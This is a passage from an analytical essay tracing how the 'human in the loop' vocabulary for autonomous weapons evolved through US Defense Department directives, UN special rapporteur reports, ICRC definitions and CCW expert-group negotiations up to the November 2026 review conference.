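DiNapoli's last objection is that the loop puts the machine at the centre and describes people by their position relative to it, when war is a human activity and AI should remain a tool. This is more a matter of emphasis than a practical fault, because a government could put people at the centre instead and still build the same weapons.

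His replacement is "meaningful human control", the phrase that the US government rejects. He would apply it to developing, selecting and engaging targets, and people could establish it by various means, including some used during design and testing. He argues that the department already applies such a standard in practice, though in a disjointed way. He and Horowitz agree that the loop is misleading and that important human decisions come before an attack. They recommend rival phrases partly because they disagree about what "control" suggests to a listener.

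His complaint that "in the loop" sets no threshold also applies to "appropriate levels of human judgment". A person's presence can satisfy "in the loop", but with "appropriate", people at least have to ask whether the person's role is good enough. The department has never published the answer for a particular weapon.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The 2023 text appears to be the latest public version of the directive as of early October 2026, a month after the deadline in the president's June memorandum. However, the department could have issued a new version with little publicity.

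The memorandum gives few instructions about the update, which should account for rapid changes in AI and ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. It mentions neither the loop nor human judgment, but it requires AI across the national security agencies to be "controllable", which it defines as people being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed".

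That definition is closer to a human on the loop than to Horowitz's decision before launch. A strict reading would exclude his air-to-air missile, which nobody can correct after launch. The department could read the definition more loosely and count software fixes between missions as corrective action. The White House has reintroduced a form of the word that the 2023 drafters removed from parts of the directive because people could not agree on what it meant.

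The order followed a dispute over who may set limits on military AI. The Pentagon demanded permission to use the AI company Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes." Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the model's use in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, writes that the memorandum left the weapons rules for the revision and did not settle who has the authority to set the limits. He wants Congress to put the revised rules into law. If Congress also defined "appropriate," the department could no longer change the word's meaning by reissuing its own directive.

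Others want the department to change the definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them rather than replacing them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) goes further and proposes treating the AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system. That system would include software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, even if a separate drone or missile delivers the force.

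The proposal affects the judgment standard as well as the classes. Horowitz relies on an informed commander who decides before the weapon is launched. If software has already chosen which targets the commander sees and recommended when to attack them, it limits how well informed that decision can be. Reviewers who examined only the missile would miss this limit.

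## Loop wording at the UN and the Red Cross after 2012

In 2011, a year before *Losing Humanity* came out, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) separated remote-controlled weapons from automated and autonomous ones in a report on how the law of armed conflict applies to modern warfare. Its examples of automated weapons were sentry guns, certain anti-vehicle mines, and munitions that use sensors to find their targets. The ICRC used "autonomous" only for machines that can learn or adapt to changing circumstances, and it did not think anyone had armed such a machine yet.

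The ICRC's classes don't depend on whether a person supervises the weapon. A sentry gun that shoots whoever approaches would be only automated in the ICRC's sense, even with no soldier watching, while Human Rights Watch would call it a human-out-of-the-loop weapon. So by the end of 2012, UN officials and diplomats had at least three vocabularies to choose from: the ICRC's, the Pentagon's and the loop terms, which they tried first.

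### Heyns and the "wider loop"

Philip Alston used all three loop phrases in his 2010 report to the UN but did not present them as a set. His successor as special rapporteur, Heyns (2013), grouped them and adopted the grouping in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. The report is dated 9 April 2013, less than five months after *Losing Humanity* and six days before Human Rights Watch published its review of the Pentagon's directive.

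Heyns called the weapons that worried him "lethal autonomous robotics", or LARs. He placed them at one end of a continuum of autonomy, where people are "out of the loop", and armed drones at the other, where there is "a human in the loop". With supervised autonomy, a "human on the loop" monitors the robot and can override its decisions.

Heyns defined LARs in nearly the words the Pentagon used for autonomous weapon systems, and added that both the Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch endorsed this definition. That was only roughly true, because the Pentagon's class includes supervised weapons such as the Phalanx, whereas Heyns had put LARs at the out-of-the-loop end of his scale. This mismatch was therefore in a UN report in 2013, before it appeared in the Congressional Research Service's briefs.

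Like Human Rights Watch, Heyns thought some supervisors were "de facto" out of the loop. Human Rights Watch had worried about operators with too little time or too many aircraft. Heyns added that a supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind the robot's decision. More time or fewer robots would not help such a supervisor much.

Heyns contributed the idea of a "wider loop". Even with LARs, he wrote, people would programme the ultimate goals, decide to activate the robot and deactivate it if necessary, while the robot turned those goals into tasks and carried them out. A month later, Schmitt and Thurnher used much the same facts to argue that humans are never really out of the loop. Heyns drew the opposite conclusion and wanted national moratoria, which, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN urges freeze on robot weapons*, would cover the production, assembly,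 transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of LARs.

The wider loop is useful because someone can be responsible for a weapon's mission without deciding on any particular attack. But it is so wide that every weapon has a human in the loop, even a landmine, because somebody had to lay it.

Heyns's moral argument seems to need a narrower loop, though he did not always write as if it did. He wrote that a person "somewhere" must decide to start using lethal force. A commander who switches on a robot in the morning might meet that requirement. But Heyns also expected that person to take responsibility for each life lost, which is difficult for a commander who never knew who the robot would attack. Elsewhere he used the loop as a moral image, writing that "taking humans out of the loop also risks taking humanity out of the loop."

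Heyns's list of existing weapons has the same weakness as Human Rights Watch's. He called the Harpy a fire-and-forget "autonomous weapon system" that detects, attacks and destroys radar emitters, yet wrote that nobody had deployed robots with full lethal autonomy. He also listed Taranis, a British prototype drone that could search for and identify enemies by itself but could engage a target only when mission command authorised it. That requirement puts a human in the loop, but Taranis could also defend itself against enemy aircraft, and Heyns did not say whether it needed authorisation to do so.

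Like Human Rights Watch, he praised the Pentagon's directive as a kind of moratorium. But he wrote only that it banned LARs unless developers followed certain procedures, and did not say it required a person in the loop.

The press mostly used one of the three phrases, "human in the loop". When Heyns presented the report in Geneva, he explained that drones still have a "human in the loop" who decides to use lethal force, and both UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* and the South China Morning Post quoted the line. He was less sure that the law required such a person. He told the trade publication Army Technology that the law does not explicitly state that a human should make the decision. This could mean that no human in the loop is required, or that the law assumes there will be one and therefore requires it. Asaro had argued for the second reading,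 and Heyns said that people were still "having to try and figure that out".

### The Campaign's own wording

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in London on 23 April 2013, two weeks after the date on Heyns's report. It preferred Human Rights Watch's term, "fully autonomous weapons", to the loop categories. Its synopsis of Heyns's report, *Report of the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), urges all countries to develop a policy on "fully autonomous weapons", although Heyns had written about LARs. The Campaign's *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’* (2013) records that campaigners lobbied at the UN in Geneva on 28 May and collected the statements that governments made in the debate two days later.

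Stop Killer Robots' *UN report on lethal autonomous robotics*, written for the general public, describes weapons that can select and kill targets "without a human being directly issuing a command". Such weapons fail Human Rights Watch's test for a human in the loop, which requires a human command. Read literally, the description also covers a weapon that an attentive supervisor could stop, because the supervisor does not issue the command. Human Rights Watch had left weapons of that kind out of its proposed ban.

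### What the machine does: "critical functions"

The ICRC gave up its 2011 classes in March 2014, when it invited government and independent experts to a meeting in Geneva. For that meeting, it defined autonomous weapons as those that can independently select and attack targets. It called acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets the weapons' "critical functions". It put that phrase in the title of a second meeting, in March 2016, and grouped the functions under two headings, selecting and attacking.

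Under the new test, a machine no longer had to be able to learn to count as autonomous. The sentry gun classed as automated in 2011 became an autonomous weapon if it chose and shot its own targets. The test also avoids confusing flying with firing. Landing on an aircraft carrier is not a critical function, so the test can be applied without deciding whether the person watching the X-47B land is on the loop.

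This definition includes some weapons that armed forces have used for decades, such as missile defences. Human Rights Watch had called these "automatic" to keep them out of its proposed ban, and Scharre and Horowitz thought that a definition covering many existing weapons was almost certainly wrong. The ICRC instead treated them as evidence of how crews keep control of a weapon that fires by itself. It could use a wide definition because it was not yet asking governments to ban any of the weapons covered.

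The term "critical functions" describes the machine and does not set a standard for the people involved. In 2016 the ICRC pointed out that people can exercise control when they develop and program a weapon, when they decide to activate it, and while it is selecting and attacking targets. Programming and activation account for most of Heyns's wider loop. The ICRC asked whether control at those stages could compensate for little or no control during the attack, but did not settle the question.

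Heyns was relieved that the 2014 meeting took the subject seriously. He had been "holding [his] breath" in case the military experts said it was not a real issue, or not yet one, according to ICLA's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems*, a page from the University of Pretoria, where he taught. He also hoped that his next report to the UN General Assembly would set out some elements of "meaningful human control", another new term.

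### How good the control is: "meaningful human control"

The term "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a small British group named after the treaty article that requires governments to review new weapons. In April 2013, the month of the Campaign's launch, it published a paper on the UK's policy. British ministers had promised that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 wanted them to explain what they meant, and proposed that the law require meaningful human control over individual attacks.

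The group later argued that someone who presses a fire button just because a computer indicates they should does not really control the attack. DiNapoli used a similar example against the loop years afterward. In a 2016 paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote that control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and a user with accurate information about the weapon and the place where it will operate. They also wrote that people must be able to apply their judgment and intervene in time, and that someone must be accountable.

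Much depends on the meaning of "individual". The Harpy might meet the standard if a commander treats a two-hour search for radars as one attack, but would almost certainly fail it if the commander treats the strike on each radar as a separate attack.

Human Rights Watch, which had made the loop categories famous, eventually based its proposals on meaningful human control. In August 2021 it called for a treaty prohibiting weapons that select and engage targets without such control, as well as weapons that target humans (Human Rights Watch, 2021). In a briefing paper that December, it proposed that the treaty cover all weapons that select and engage targets "on the basis of sensor inputs" (Human Rights Watch, 2021). The treaty would therefore apply to these weapons whether or not a person supervised them, and supervision would be one way to show that people had enough control.

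### Eleven principles without a loop

Governments took up the subject under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) at a four-day expert meeting in May 2014. The French chairman's report recorded interest in meaningful human control and requests for more study of it. The United States opposed the phrase because it thought the wording implied an unrealistic level of supervision. The CCW works by consensus, so a phrase that one military power firmly opposes is unlikely to reach an agreed text.

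In late 2016 the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Three years later they endorsed eleven guiding principles, which use neither the loop phrases nor "meaningful human control". The principles require humans to retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. "Human-machine interaction", which may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure that the weapon's use complies with the law. The weapon should also operate within a responsible chain of human command and control.

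"Interaction" is the vaguest of these terms. Governments that want a person to watch each attack could agree to it, and so could governments satisfied with good testing beforehand. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, a chair's summary of the group's work went further, calling for a human operator or commander to exercise judgement over "the operational context", including through limits on the weapon and on how people use it. This is close to the Pentagon's standard, but it at least specifies what the judgement is about.

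Loop phrases remained in use mainly in documents and remarks that nobody had to negotiate. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023) has a section headed "Human in the loop". American officials have also continued to use the phrase, as the Pentagon official did in June 2026. It is short and easy to picture, which helps in an interview, but in a treaty governments would have to agree on where the loop begins.

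### The draft of December 2025

From 2024 the GGE worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. A November 2024 version already treated human control and judgement as essential, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contains no loop wording. It characterises a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in these tasks.

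The ICRC clearly influenced this part. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that on the last day of the September 2025 session, delegates discussed wording the ICRC had suggested on critical functions. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* gives the same date for the chairman's "additional thoughts" on critical functions.

The word "and" could matter in this characterisation, because a weapon must be able to do all three things, identify, select and engage. If people mark twenty vehicles as enemy vehicles and a drone then decides which to attack, the drone selects and engages, but people have arguably done the identifying. A government could therefore claim that the drone is not a LAWS.

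The standard for people is separate from the characterisation. The group wrote that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that LAWS comply with international law. This combines the American noun with the campaigners' one, and "context-appropriate" is about as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate". But the group also listed ways to meet the standard, which the Pentagon had not done. Governments should:

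- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon may undertake by itself
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning
- ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself

Because of the "and/or", the last measure does not require a human on the loop. A loitering munition that self-destructs after two hours without finding a target would satisfy it, even if nobody could recall the munition.

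The draft also asks governments to prevent automation bias "as much as possible", a problem that Human Rights Watch had described in 2012. According to Stop Killer Robots, an earlier draft had included weapons that "require only nominal human input after activation". This wording could have covered weapons whose operators act only as a formality, but the December text omits it.

"Meaningful human control" remained in use in the discussions. At a consultation in January 2026, one delegation wanted to prohibit systems that did not allow for either meaningful human control or the group's own standard, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted over 40 governments willing to negotiate on the basis of the draft when the March session began and over 70 by the end of the week.

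### The report of September 2026

The GGE adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on an international law blog. But delegates finished in the early hours of 5 September, after the chairman suggested that they "stop the clock". InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, quotes in translation the agreed characterisation, which covers one or more weapons that can together identify, select and engage a target with force, without human intervention.

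Before the adoption, which took place without a vote, In den Bosch stated for the record how the group understood the paragraph. His remarks appear in a United Nations transcript that was generated by software and is not an official record. He explained that the characterisation depends on "what a system is capable of doing". The group had considered, but not adopted, proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function.

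He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. If people choose only a category and the weapon selects which objects in it to attack, the weapon still fits the characterisation.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive had defined a specific target group in almost the same way, and also used a formation as its example. The American text may have been the model, though other governments could have had their own reasons for adopting the distinction. Sari (2026), in a working paper on how autonomous weapons select targets, cites the directive alongside a version of the chairman's characterisation. Governments drew the line where the directive does, according to who chose the target and regardless of supervision.

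The table applies the chairman's explanation to weapons that the loop categories found difficult.

| Weapon | Loop category | September 2026 characterisation |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a ship the crew chose | In, if the launch order counts as the command | Probably outside: people determined the target |
| Harpy | Out | Inside: people choose only a kind of target |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | On, or in effect out | Inside: it can do all three tasks by itself, even if the crew can stop it |
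| Korean sentry robot, if it has an automatic mode | Depends on the mode | Inside, even while a soldier commands each shot |

The missile is still hard to classify. Its seeker may be able to find a ship that nobody chose, which is an argument for including it. In den Bosch said the sentences about targets should be "read together and consistently", but governments will probably disagree about what that means for such a missile.

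The wording of the human standard also changed. A week later, In den Bosch spoke of "control and human judgment", according to the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Türkiye had used the same expression on the last day of the session. In the December draft, "human" came before both nouns and could apply to both. In the new order it applies only to judgment, so a government might argue that software can provide some of the control. Neither speaker made that argument, and the change may only be a compromise over which noun comes first.

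Türkiye stated for the record that these references do not create new legal standards or require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. The United States had also sought flexibility on human judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the final report "significantly watered down". Austria, which joined the consensus, complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Campaigners had expected some of this. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a 1 September event, held alongside the talks, whose title includes "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

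By this time almost everyone was in favour of human control. Austria told the preparatory meeting that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons and wanted a binding protocol to ensure this. Russia called human control an important element in complying with the law, but said each state should decide the forms and methods of that control and saw no need for new restrictions. We can therefore learn little about a government's position from its use of the word "control" unless it also says who would check that control.

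### The General Assembly and the review conference

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so one government cannot block a phrase there. Even so, its first resolution on autonomous weapons, in December 2023, used neither loop wording nor "meaningful human control". The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on several matters, including "the role of humans in the use of force", a neutral phrase that suits a request for opinions. In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution in which, according to the ICRC, 163 states called for negotiating an instrument.

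The ICRC now wanted rules about targets as well as human control. For the GGE's last session, ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature, but a house becomes a military objective only when soldiers fight from it. Under this proposal, a sentry robot that shot at people by itself would be illegal even if a soldier watched it closely. The ban Human Rights Watch proposed in 2012 would have allowed the robot if the soldier could really step in.

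The CCW's review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that governments agreed instead to have a group of experts spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of the year. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

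In the remarks Anews reports, Nakamitsu, the conference president and the ICRC discussed what to prohibit and how binding the rules should be, but none mentioned the loop. The experts still have to write the standard of human judgment or control into an instrument all the parties can accept. According to Reuters, the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and either could block a protocol.
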